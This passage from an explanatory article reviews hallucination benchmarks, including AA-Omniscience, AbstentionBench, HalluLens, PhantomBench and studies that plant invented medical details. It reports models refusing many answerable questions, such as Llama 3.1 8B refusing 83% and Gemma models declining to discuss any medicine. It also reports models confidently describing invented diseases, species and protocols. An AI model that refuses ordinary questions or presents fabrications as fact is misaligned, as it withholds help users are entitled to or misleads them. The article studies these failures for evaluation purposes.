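Model B gets 15 more questions right than A and gives the same number of false answers. But its rate in the last column is much worse, because its 20 errors are divided by 25 questions instead of 40. Model C has the lowest rate in two of the three columns, but it gets few questions right, and a third of the answers it gives are wrong. A hallucination rate therefore means little without the model's accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly.

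None of these columns measures over-abstention. Model C may have lacked the answer to all 85 questions it skipped, or it may have been able to answer half of them. One way to find out is to ask again and tell the model to guess. Judging by Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini could have answered roughly one in eleven of its skipped questions correctly, counting lucky guesses, so it gave up fairly few correct answers to avoid many errors.

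### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, uses the rate in the last column. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, tried them on models from many labs to make sure they were hard, and reworded or removed ambiguous ones. Each question has one short answer, such as the type of error JavaScript throws when a program uses the "delete" operator on "super.prop".

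The models have no search engine or other tools. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and told that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A separate model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, to be given to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

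If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two main measures are

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The index deducts one point for every wrong answer, so a guess breaks even when it has a 50% chance of being right. Model A would score 40. A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, but none of those models attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

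The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own, as the launch results show. GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of only 26%, so the paper puts it among the more reliable models. But 26% of the 84% that Haiku didn't answer correctly is about 22% of all questions, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Haiku was far better at abstaining, but the answers it gave were no more trustworthy than GPT-5's. Leaving out partially correct answers, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's.

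In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The firm says it removed the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones, and added new ones. It also changed the grading model and renamed the index the net score. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

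The results also count towards the firm's Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience is worth up to 10 of the Index's 100 points, and a low hallucination rate up to 5. Suppose model A stopped abstaining and got half of its 20 skipped questions right. Its accuracy would rise from 60% to 70% and its net score would stay at 40, but its Index points would fall from 8.5 to 7 because its hallucination rate would rise to 100%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted, a prominent ranking in which guessing can lower a model's score. Oddly, though, a model that never answered would still get 5 of the 15 points.

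### Scores in autumn 2026

Models from Google and Anthropic have the three highest net scores listed on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. Figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published ones, so rounding may put them off by a point or more.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
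| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |

The 50% for Opus 5.5 comes from the firm's late October announcement about Gemini 4 Carbon. Its November announcement about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reports a 59% rate for that model at maximum effort.

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the list, but on more than two thirds of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Carbon answers fewer questions correctly but ranks higher because it abstains much more often. Someone who can check every answer might reasonably prefer Fable, but Carbon looks much safer for someone who can't.

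The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Argon is not among the top three for net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In an older listing, Artificial Analysis gave an even lower rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably abstained on nearly everything, like model C.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon a rate of 4.2%, but the firm's own page lists 11%. Voss most likely confused the two Gemini models, since 4.2% rounds to Argon's 4%. Voss may instead have calculated wrong answers as a share of all questions, but for Carbon that share is about 4.6%, slightly too high to match. Voss also describes the figure as the share of "the time" that the model hallucinates, which AA-Omniscience does not measure.

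Every score should be reported with the model's effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. In *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning*, Dickson (2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95% to 98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. With extra reasoning, models recalled up to 65% of the facts they couldn't recall directly. A model on a low setting may therefore have to guess or abstain on questions it could answer on a higher one.

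Rates can be compared over time only within one version of the test. In September 2026, before version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The questions had changed by the time GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59%, so the higher rate doesn't mean that OpenAI's models got worse again. Earlier, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the new model's rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Drops this large between successive models suggest that developers can reduce guessing substantially, and at least in Astra's case accuracy did not fall.

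### AbstentionBench

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer. AbstentionBench tests whether models recognise questions that they should not answer definitively. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets and tested 20 leading models of the time. The datasets include five kinds of question (the examples here are only illustrations):

- The answer is unknown, as with the winner of an election in 2060.
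- The question is underspecified, such as "How old was she when she won?" with no indication of who "she" is.
- The question has a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?"
- The answer is subjective, such as which Beatles album is best.
- The model's information is out of date, as it may be for the current holder of a political office.

Questions with false premises are the closest match to the badger idiom. A model can't handle them by being cautious about obscure facts, because it first has to notice that something in the question is wrong.

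The models did poorly on the benchmark overall, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. This training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects it focuses on. One plausible reason is that the training problems nearly always have solutions, so a model gets little practice at concluding that a problem has none.

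Reasoning models may still detect when a problem can't be solved. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that they have some internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain explicitly. Similarly, the familiarity features in Gemma registered unfamiliar names but did not reliably make the model decline to answer.

Scores for newer models give only indirect, mixed evidence on whether this is still true. Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon rarely give wrong answers in place of abstaining on AA-Omniscience, even at high effort, so extensive reasoning evidently doesn't have to ruin abstention. GPT-5.6 Sol's 92% and Fable 5.1's 69%, both at maximum effort, look more like the older pattern. But these scores don't compare the same model before and after reasoning training, so they can't isolate its effect. A model could also learn to abstain on obscure factual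 questions, especially when the instructions encourage it, and still accept false premises.

### What developers report

Developers also publish results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, but these are often hard to interpret. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from OpenAI includes an internal hallucination test, but Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that it gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. A measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way if the test has 100 items, but less than one point if it has 3,000.

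Figures for older OpenAI models show that the unit of counting matters as much as the denominator. Aigazine reports these results from the system card for GPT-5.2:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two columns are compatible because a response usually contains several claims. If every response made seven independent claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, about 5.5% of responses would contain an error. The rates are far below those on AA-Omniscience partly because OpenAI used prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are presumably mostly about things the model knows well. Web search may also have helped the models, so these figures don't reliably show how accurate they are from memory.

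Relative figures are even less informative. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. The rate could have fallen from 40% to 19%, or from 2% to just under 1%. On conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, the reduction was 37.3%.

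Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview separates kinds of failure that OpenAI's figures combine. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the card, lists tests for factual hallucinations, hallucinations about the user's input, resistance to false premises and giving in to pressure. Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly all the honesty measures. The false-premise test is the most relevant to invented terms, but a comparison with earlier Claude models doesn't show how often Mythos Preview still accepts a false premise.

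### What these tests miss

Most of the questions behind these scores are about obscure details of things that exist. A model may have read a lot about JavaScript without learning which error "super.prop" produces. As with the Karpathy error, the topic is familiar and only the detail is missing, so a model that guesses on most AA-Omniscience questions might still decline to define an invented term. A general tendency to abstain probably helps in both cases, but these scores don't measure how much.

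Very new words are also nearly absent. Fewer than 2% of the questions in the original AA-Omniscience were about information that first became available in 2025, the year the test came out. Private terms like "blue freeze" can't appear in a test that draws its questions from published sources.

The instructions also affect how often models guess. AA-Omniscience includes an instruction that abstaining is better than being wrong. Users rarely give that instruction, so models may well guess more often in ordinary use than their scores suggest.

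Invented terms also require a different calculation, because no definition of them can be correct. If a model explains 20 out of 100 invented terms as though they were real and declines to explain the other 80, it has hallucinated on 20% of the questions but on 100% of those it attempted. The 20% is the useful figure, but interpreting it also requires knowing how often the same model refuses to explain equally obscure real terms. Tests built from invented terms, such as PhantomBench, directly measure the share of all questions on which a model hallucinates.

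## Tests with invented terms

Unlike most factual tests, a test with invented terms doesn't need an answer key. Answer keys take work to write and usually contain some mistakes. If "cycloidal inverted electromagnon" refers to nothing, any description of it is false, so a grader only has to decide whether the model described it or declined. Researchers can generate thousands of such terms and replace them when the old ones leak into training data.

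A test with an invented term works only if the term refers to nothing and the grader can tell an explanation from a refusal, and both conditions are harder to meet than they seem.

Early tests of this kind include ALCUNA (Yin et al., 2023), which uses artificial entities, and HypoTermQA (Uluoglakci and Temizel, 2024), which uses hypothetical terms. Two later benchmarks are larger, and their results are easier to compare with each other because several of the same models were tested on both.

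### Fake species and fake shops

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, asked 13 models about two sorts of invented name. For the first sort, they mixed words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, producing species such as "Penapis lusitanica". They then checked each invented name against the list of real ones. This gave 2,000 names in each of the four groups.

They had language models brainstorm names for businesses, events and product brands, such as Storyhouse for a Hong Kong bookshop, and used a web search to check that the names did not exist. Models often recognise their own inventions as fake, so two models proposed names and a third combined them. This gave another 1,950 names.

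The questions are worded as if the invented thing exists, as in "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" Another model judged whether each answer treated the thing as real. The false acceptance rate is the share of all questions that got such an answer, so it is in effect a hallucination rate.

The table gives results for eight of the models. The last column comes from a different part of HalluLens and shows how often the model refused to answer short questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

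| Model | Accepted mixed names | Accepted brainstormed names | Refused answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 7% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 15% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69% | 10% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 8% |

All 13 models did worse on the mixed names than on the brainstormed ones. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but its table is clear.) An invented two-part Latin name looks just like a real one, and training text contains many obscure species that get only a line or two, so a model can easily produce a vague description of a plant. An invented printer brand such as JetPrintIMIO presumably looks more suspicious.

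Llama 3.1 8B refused most questions of any kind (last column), so its low score for accepting invented names is little evidence that it can tell them from real ones. Llama 3.3 70B refused far fewer real questions than Llama 3.1 70B and accepted more invented names, which also suggests that a general willingness to answer accounts for much of the score. It can't be the only factor, because Claude 3 Haiku refused 64% of the answerable questions and still accepted 69% of the mixed names.

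Bang and colleagues count every refusal to answer a Wikipedia question as a false refusal because they assume the models were trained on Wikipedia. This is a little harsh, since a model may not have learned an obscure fact that was in its training data, and would then be right to abstain.

A model may also refuse to answer for reasons unrelated to the name. Google's Gemma 2 models declined to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so they got full credit for rejecting the fake ones.

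### How PhantomBench makes its terms

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), released in June, is a much larger test. Of its 62,411 invented items, 36,901 are technical terms from medicine, science and law, and the other 25,510 are names, mostly of events such as festivals, elections and battles.

To invent a technical term, their program collects the words in a list of real terms, cuts them at common prefixes and suffixes, and joins the start of one word to the end of another. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". The program then takes a real term and replaces half of its words with other real words or blended ones. "Nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry".

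Event names need a different method because they usually combine a stock pattern with something specific. The program treats frequent word sequences as patterns and rarer ones as the specific part, then recombines them. For example, it combines "Battle for" and "Wagner" to make "Battle for Wagner".

The program then looks up each candidate in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text for training language models. It tries four ways of capitalising the candidate and discards the candidate if it finds any exact match.

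Two people rated a small sample of invented and real terms and names from 1 to 5 for plausibility and specificity. Invented technical terms scored 3.9 for plausibility and rare real ones 3.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the raters agreed on the plausibility of terms hardly more often than chance would predict, so this is weak evidence that the invented terms are about as plausible as real ones. Invented names scored clearly lower than real ones for specificity, 2.6 against 3.6. Some are also rather clumsy, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital", and a careful forger could probably write names that are harder to reject.

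Jung and Gonen asked four kinds of question about each item: whether it exists, what it means, when it originated or took place, and where. Unlike "Does the term 'X' actually exist?", the question "Where was 'X' discovered?" falsely presupposes that X exists.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers. It counted an answer as an abstention if the tested model expressed enough uncertainty, pointed out a problem with the question, asked for context, or answered a corrected version of the question. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions on which the tested model did not abstain.

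### Asking whether a term exists and asking what it means

Jung and Gonen ran six small, widely downloaded models on the whole benchmark. The table gives their hallucination rates, averaged over 17 categories of term and name.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
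| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |
| All six | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 25.1% |

On average, the models hallucinated about twice as often when asked what a term means (33.4%) as when asked whether it exists (16.2%). Gemma 3 12B raises both averages, but without it they still differ, at roughly 23% and 10%. Jung and Gonen explain that a model is more likely to make something up when the question presupposes that the thing exists. The rate for questions about meaning is more relevant in practice, because someone who comes across a strange term will usually ask what it means.

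Presupposition can't be the whole explanation, though. Asking when a term was "first identified" presupposes its existence just as much as asking what it means. Yet Llama 3.1 8B gave a date for only 1.4% of the items, even though it wrongly accepted 10.0% of them when asked directly whether they existed. A date is a precise claim, but a meaning can be vague, and a model can nearly always assemble one from the words. Jung and Gonen suggest a similar explanation for why, on a smaller set of terms, questions about a term's origin, uses or relation to other terms also produced more hallucinations than questions about dates and places.

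The type of term also matters. The average hallucination rate was 47% for questions about the meaning of invented disease names such as "hemophilia lymphoma", and 22% for a group of medical terms that includes blended words such as "Convulorrhea" and "Clutterine". The groups differ in other ways, and the second is fairly small, with 302 items. But the pattern fits the earlier point about "blue freeze" and other terms built from ordinary words. It is also further evidence against the tokeniser being the cause, because the tokeniser splits "Convulorrhea" into stranger pieces than it does "hemophilia lymphoma".

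### Gemini, larger models and specialised models

For other models, Jung and Gonen used a sample of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 2.8% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but explained 35.0% of them when asked what they meant.

So the model had some basis for rejecting most of these terms but often failed to use it, unless it replies "no" whenever someone questions an odd-looking term. For names of events and works, the two rates were nearly equal. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 29.3% of the names when asked directly and explained 28.6%. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash explained about a third of the terms and about a third of the names.

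All of these models now have newer successors. Google's current models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, rarely guess on AA-Omniscience and may well do better on invented terms too, but their PhantomBench results do not seem to be available.

Larger models were not consistently better. In the Qwen 3 family, the share of invented terms that the model explained fell from 23% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8% at 14 billion, then rose to 14% at 32 billion. Llama's rate rose from 26% at 8 billion parameters to 51% at 70 billion. HalluLens also found an increase between these sizes of Llama 3.1, but the 405-billion-parameter version did best of all. The rate may rise with size partly because a larger model has learned more about haemophilia and lymphoma, for example, and so has more material for explaining an invented disease that combines them. But developers also post-train each model differently,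 and neither benchmark can separate the two effects.

Reasoning models were worse than most of the others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, at low reasoning effort, explained 55% of the invented terms and named a place for 73% of them, though it said only 4% existed when asked. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to reason explained 67%. This fits AbstentionBench's finding that reasoning training made abstention worse. But Jung and Gonen compared different models, not the same model before and after training. Gemma 3 12B, which they don't class as a reasoning model, explained 87% of the same terms.

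At medium effort, GPT-OSS-20B had hallucination rates of 41% for meaning and 44% for place, both lower than at low effort. However, the model often ran out of space before it reached an answer, and Jung and Gonen left those cases out. It finished 80% of the questions about meaning. Even if it had hallucinated on all the others, the rate would have been about 53%, slightly below the 55% at low effort, so the improvement for meaning is real but may be small. For place, the model finished only a quarter of the questions, which is too few to show anything.

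Training on medical or legal text helped one model and harmed two others:

| Subject | General model | Specialised version |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90% | MedGemma 4B: 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 67% | BioMistral 7B: 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 64% | SaulLM 7B: 90% |

The figures are averages over the four kinds of question. Although SaulLM is a legal model, it is a much riskier choice than a general model for checking an odd legal phrase. One possible cause is that specialised training texts contain many confident explanations of technical terms and few admissions of ignorance. This effect would follow from Kang and colleagues' work on fine-tuning, but Jung and Gonen did not test for it.

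### The same models on both tests

Four models took both HalluLens and PhantomBench, and their scores differ a great deal. The table gives shares of all questions.

| Model | HalluLens, mixed names | HalluLens, brainstormed names | PhantomBench, questions about meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59% | 21% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 34% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 51% |

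Mistral is the worst on all three measures, but Qwen is the second worst on HalluLens and the best on PhantomBench. Qwen's rate on PhantomBench is a sixth of its HalluLens rate for mixed names.

The wording of the questions may account for some of this difference. HalluLens's questions state what kind of thing the term refers to ("the animal Penapis lusitanica"), which more strongly presupposes that the thing exists and gives the model a category to start from. PhantomBench's questions about a term's meaning often leave the category open. The two tests also use different terms and judges. A figure such as Qwen's 11% hallucination rate on invented terms therefore depends on the test, and the ranking of models on one test may not carry over to another.

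### Do invented terms predict behaviour on rare ones?

People seldom ask about randomly generated disease names, so a test with invented terms is mainly useful if it predicts how models handle rare real terms. To test this, Jung and Gonen asked eight models the same kinds of question about real terms and names. They classed an item as rare if it had at most 15 matches in Dolma, and as common if it had at least 500.

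Eight models and four kinds of question, with terms and names treated separately, gave 64 combinations. Across these, the abstention rate for invented items correlated at 0.755 with the rate for rare items, but at only 0.322 with the rate for common ones. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation the rates have in common, about 57% for rare items and 10% for common ones. The combinations are not independent, since each model appears in eight of them, but the difference is large.

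The models also abstained in similar ways on rare and invented items, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a typo. On common items, they more often treated the term as real but declined to answer the specific question.

Jung and Gonen conclude that invented terms can stand in for rare ones. This is reasonable for predicting how often a model will attempt an answer, but the correlation doesn't show that the attempts are equally likely to be wrong. Every description of "entermolecule chemistry" is false, while a description of a rare beetle may be right, and the comparison did not score the accuracy of answers about real items. A model that abstained on both kinds of term would get a perfect score on PhantomBench while withholding whatever it had learned about the beetle.

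The best scorers, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, abstained most on invented items, but they also tended to abstain more than other models on common ones. This is consistent with HalluLens, where Llama refused 83% of answerable questions. Some of the abstentions on common terms were probably justified, because many real concepts have no date or place of origin to name.

### Invented details in medical cases

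An invented term is easier to notice when it is the subject of the question, as in these benchmarks, than when it is one detail among many. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 simulated patient cases, each with a single invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Physicians checked the cases, and six models then responded to them.

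HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives "serum neurostatin" and "cardiac spiral sign" as examples of the invented details. One model described the invented Helkand Disease as "a rare genetic disorder characterized by intestinal malabsorption and diarrhea".

Omar and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail. This definition is lenient, because a model passes if it silently ignores the detail, and a doctor who had mistyped the name of a test would want to know. Even so, 50% to 82% of responses were hallucinations. (The abstract gives this range for all prompting methods, but it can't include the cautionary prompt described below, with which one model hallucinated in 23% of responses.) Short versions of the cases produced slightly more hallucinations than long ones.

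One of the two remedies the researchers tried was setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero, so that it always picks the most probable token. This made no significant difference, as one would expect if an explanation was already the most probable response. In that case, removing the randomness would only make the model give that explanation more consistently.

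The other remedy was a cautionary prompt, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes as a single line reminding the model that the information provided might be inaccurate. The prompt lowered the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, from 53% to 23%. One of the senior researchers says in the announcement that the reminder cut errors "nearly in half". That overstates the drop in the average, which was a third, though GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half.

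In a follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5. Without the warning, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With the warning, the rate fell to 7.67%.

That is a far larger drop than any reported in the first study. It suggests that GPT-5 could identify most of the invented details but accepted them unless the prompt gave it a reason to check. This default may be sensible for most users, who do not ask about fictional tests. But a doctor who has misread a colleague's handwriting won't think to add the warning, so the developer of a medical assistant would have to build it in.

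A permanent warning that its information may be wrong might also make a model doubt real but uncommon tests, which the hallucination rate would not show. Researchers could check for this by adding rare real tests to the same cases and counting how often the model wrongly rejects them. The same problem arose with Xiao and colleagues' hint about false premises.

A realistic setting seems to cause errors even without invented terms. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a larger study from February 2026, which tested nine models with more than a million prompts and found that models can repeat false medical claims that appear in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions.

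### Which hallucinations matter?

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, by Allaf and Ozcan (2026), tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 100 questions about orthodontics, the straightening of teeth. The models ran without web search in May and June 2026. Forty-five of the questions included something invented. In 20 of these, the invention was the subject of the question. In the other 25, it was a detail in an otherwise realistic question, such as a non-existent brace system in a list of real ones.

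Of the 500 responses, 89.8% contained some kind of hallucination. Most of these hallucinations were citations that the researchers could not verify. The researchers judged that only 13.0% of the responses contained something that could change a patient's treatment, such as a detailed account of a clinical protocol that doesn't exist.

The share of responses with any hallucination ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, but the share with a hallucination that could affect treatment ranged only from 10% to 16%. Llama ranked last partly because it gave 10.8 citations per response, compared with Claude's 3.0.

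Nearly all the potentially harmful content was in responses to questions with an invented element. It appeared in 26.7% of those responses and 1.8% of the others. Part of this difference comes from the coding rules, because a response could count as describing a fake protocol only if the question had an invented element. Within the 45 questions, the rate was similar whether the invented element was the subject (29.0%) or a detail (24.8%).

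That last comparison goes against the idea that a passing detail is much harder to catch. But the two sets of questions used different inventions, and Allaf and Ozcan's severity scale affects the result. On that scale, an invented protocol could count as harmful, while an invented clinical trial counted only as an obstacle to checking. They devised the scale after their main analysis and call it exploratory.

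### Is the term really invented?

A term can be missing from a collection of text and still refer to something. Dolma contains little text from after 2023, so PhantomBench could include a term that came into use in 2024 and that a newer model has learned. An exact search for "carotid stenosis" would also miss variants such as "stenosis of the carotid artery". And no public collection would show that a company uses one of the benchmark's terms as private jargon.

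HalluLens has a similar weakness with species. Its list has about 145,000 records, while biologists have named well over a million species, so some of its fake animals could be real ones that the list leaves out. But a random pair of Latin words will rarely match a real species name, because there are vastly more possible pairs than species.

Such accidents make very low rates on these tests less certain than high ones. If 2% of PhantomBench's items were real, Gemma 3's rate of 86.7% on questions about meaning would hardly change, but correct answers about those items could account for all of Llama 3.1 8B's 1.4% on questions about dates.

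Invented terms can also become familiar to later models, which may train on published lists of the terms or on articles that discuss them. This may happen with bixonimania, a fake disease that researchers planted online. HalluLens therefore generates new names for each evaluation, and Jung and Gonen's program can make new terms from any list of real ones.

### Fair guesses and hedged answers

The rule that any description of an invented term is false works well for "Penapis lusitanica", if the model claims to describe an actual animal. It works less well for PhantomBench's "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so any doctor would read the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole. A model that said so would be interpreting the words correctly, much as Google's overview did with the badger idiom. It would be at fault only if it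 presented this as an established diagnosis, or added a typical age of onset and a survival rate.

In principle, PhantomBench's judge could accept an answer that breaks a term into parts and offers a guess, as long as the answer expressed enough uncertainty, but how much is enough is a matter of opinion. Bang and colleagues quote an answer in which a Claude model falsely described the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering species native to Mexico, then ended on a modest note by saying that this was about all it could confidently provide.

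Judges can also err in the other direction. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into types, one of which was answers that avoid the question but treat the invented thing as real, for example by saying that it was not released on any particular date. Such an answer would lead a user to believe that the thing exists.

HalluLens and PhantomBench both checked their judges against people. HalluLens's judge agreed with human assessments 94.8% of the time, which is good, but a judge that is wrong about one answer in twenty can't establish that Llama 3.1 405B accepted exactly 2.28% of the brainstormed names. PhantomBench's judge passed a statistical test against four human annotators on 120 answers, though the test gives an automated judge some leeway for being cheaper than a person. That judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers. Llama 3.1 70B was likewise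 both a judge and a test subject in HalluLens.

Allaf and Ozcan used fixed rules instead of a judge for much of their coding. They counted a response to an invented item as a fabrication if it had at least 500 characters and contained none of 36 patterns that signal uncertainty. This rule is easy to reproduce, but it would misclassify a long, correct reply that the item does not exist unless the patterns also catch flat denials. The treatment of failed checks mattered more. In 78 responses, the only "hallucination" was a citation that the researchers could not assess because their database request had failed. Leaving those responses out lowered the overall rate from 89.8% to 74.2%.

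Even a correctly identified abstention can contain false statements. Jung and Gonen examined 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific factual claims about related things. In 11 of these, or 17% of all 64, some of that information was wrong or made up. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. When they asked Qwen 3 8B about the invented "Delta Air train crash", it correctly replied that no such event appeared to be well documented. It then claimed that a train derailment near the airport in Atlanta had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017, which the researchers marked as a hallucination.

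## New words that are real: recall, inference and denial

A model that replied "I don't recognise this term" to every question would get a perfect score on PhantomBench but zero on a test of real new words. Neologisms therefore need separate tests of whether a model has learned a recent word and, if not, whether it can work out the meaning from the word's parts or from a sentence that uses it.

These tests have the opposite weakness. They mostly count correct definitions, so a made-up definition and an "I don't know" both score zero. A low score means a model couldn't define the words, but not necessarily that it hallucinated.

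### New forms, blends and new senses

NEO-BENCH, an early benchmark, contains 2,505 English neologisms that emerged around 2020 to 2023. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms*, Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024) divide them into new expressions for new concepts, such as "long covid"; blends of existing words, such as "doomscrolling"; and old words with new senses, such as "ice" for a petrol or diesel car that takes up a charging space for electric ones.

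For their main result, they took 100 English sentences that each contained a neologism, and replaced the neologism with a common word in a second version of each. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and commercial systems such as Google Translate correctly translated about 34% to 47% of the original sentences into Chinese, compared with 67% to 73% of the altered ones. Those systems are long out of date, and newer models have probably learned most of these words. But the comparison isolates the effect of a single new word unusually well, because the rest of the sentence stayed nearly the same.

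New senses led to the fewest correct definitions and translations, even though models found these words the easiest to predict in a sentence. The models tended to give the usual meaning instead. Phrases made of ordinary words can cause similar trouble. Asked about an "angel shot", one model described a cocktail of whiskey and cream, when the phrase is really a code that tells a bartender a customer is unsafe. As with "blue freeze", nothing about it looks unfamiliar. (The tokeniser cut words for new concepts into the shortest pieces, yet models defined those words best, which is one more reason not to blame the tokeniser.)

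*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese neologisms. Kimi-K2.5 did best, correctly defining 67.7% of them. GPT-5.1 defined 50.9%, and most models scored below 40%. Newness can't fully explain the low scores, because some of the expressions, such as "886" for "bye-bye", have been around for many years. GPT-5.1's results suggest that a model can be strong in general and still have learned little of one language's slang. It was especially far behind Kimi on abbreviations made from the Latin spelling of Chinese phrases, defining 47.4% of them correctly against Kimi's 76.6%.

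The benchmark includes 850 new senses of old words. For example, the Chinese for "fish farming" now also means keeping several romantic prospects going at once. GPT-5.1 defined 54.9% of these senses correctly when given only the word. When it had to pick the one sentence out of four that used the new sense, it was right 96.5% of the time. However, the other three sentences all used the ordinary meaning, so a model could succeed by spotting the odd one out without working out the new sense.

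### Korean words before and after the cutoff

None of these figures separates words that were in a model's training data from words that appeared too late to be included. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) does this by dating 4,271 Korean neologisms and comparing the dates with each model's knowledge cutoff.

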